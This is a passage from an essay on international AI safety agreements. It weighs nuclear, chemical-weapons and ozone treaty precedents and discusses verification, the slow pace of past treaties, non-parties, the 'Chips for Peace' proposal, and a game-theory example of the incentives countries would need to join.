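People who find the precedents encouraging point out that enemies have reached agreements before. Gan observes that rivals cooperate more easily when the shared stake is large and the players are few, as they would be in a pause between the two leading AI powers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the IAEA, and the Chemical Weapons Convention with its own inspectorate, as the strongest precedents because they combine legal obligations with technical inspection. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that some proposals favour two-country treaties as more feasible in the short term. It also notes that the IAEA's mandate grew after its founding, an example of how institutions can start with limited powers and acquire more.

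Hatz lists the main objections to the nuclear analogy. AI has uses throughout the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a reason to study the history, but not to expect the same results. Scher and colleagues are similarly careful, saying that the precedents for their draft treaty demonstrate that governments can carry out such measures, but not that the measures will work.

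*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that the Montreal Protocol on ozone worked when there was clear scientific consensus, alternatives to the harmful chemicals and money for poorer countries. It contrasts this with AI, which moves faster, involves more diverse actors and has more immediate consequences for competition. Governments could quickly arrange the money for AI if they wished, but consensus and a technical alternative depend partly on research.

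Verification can also be harder between military rivals. Gan cites work by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. A full map of a country's data centres might considerably help an enemy plan an attack, unlike reports of CFC production under the Montreal Protocol.

The nuclear and ozone agreements also came slowly. Governments took 23 years after the first bomb to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning to agree on limits for CFCs. The ozone treaty took another 22 years to reach universal membership. The estimates of algorithmic progress imply that the compute needed to train a dangerous model could fall a hundredfold in one to six years. An AI agreement could take effect as quickly as the Montreal Protocol, which did so 15 months after its adoption,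 but it would have to gain members several times faster.

Until others joined, an AI agreement that began with few parties would have to deal with non-parties. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) says that non-parties would need to be "sufficiently cautious, behind, deterred, or otherwise blocked", and falling compute requirements would make it harder to keep them behind or block them.

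Hatz describes Cullen O'Keefe's proposal, "Chips for Peace", which combines elements of the nuclear and ozone agreements. Its members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely and together restrict nonmembers' access to essential inputs. Hatz also cites Emery-Xu and colleagues, who warn that clubs of advanced states can deepen global inequality, a familiar criticism of the nuclear treaty. Sharing the benefits would help answer that criticism and give outsiders a reason to join.

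Barrett and Dannenberg's example gives a rough idea of how large the benefits would have to be. With trade worth 3 units per partner, a country that keeps 5 units by staying out will join once three others have. If it could keep more than 14 units, it would stay out even after all four others had joined. A government that expected a decisive military advantage from superintelligence might well be in that position. If it kept 20 units by staying out, it would get 28 units outside the agreement and 22 inside, so the members would have to offer it more than 6 units to join.

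The first parties to an AI agreement might also have to keep paying other countries to stay in it. Once a CFC factory had switched to substitutes, its owner had little reason to switch back, so keeping its country in the ozone treaty became cheaper. A country that agreed not to train a dangerous model would still be tempted to train one, and doing so would get cheaper every year.
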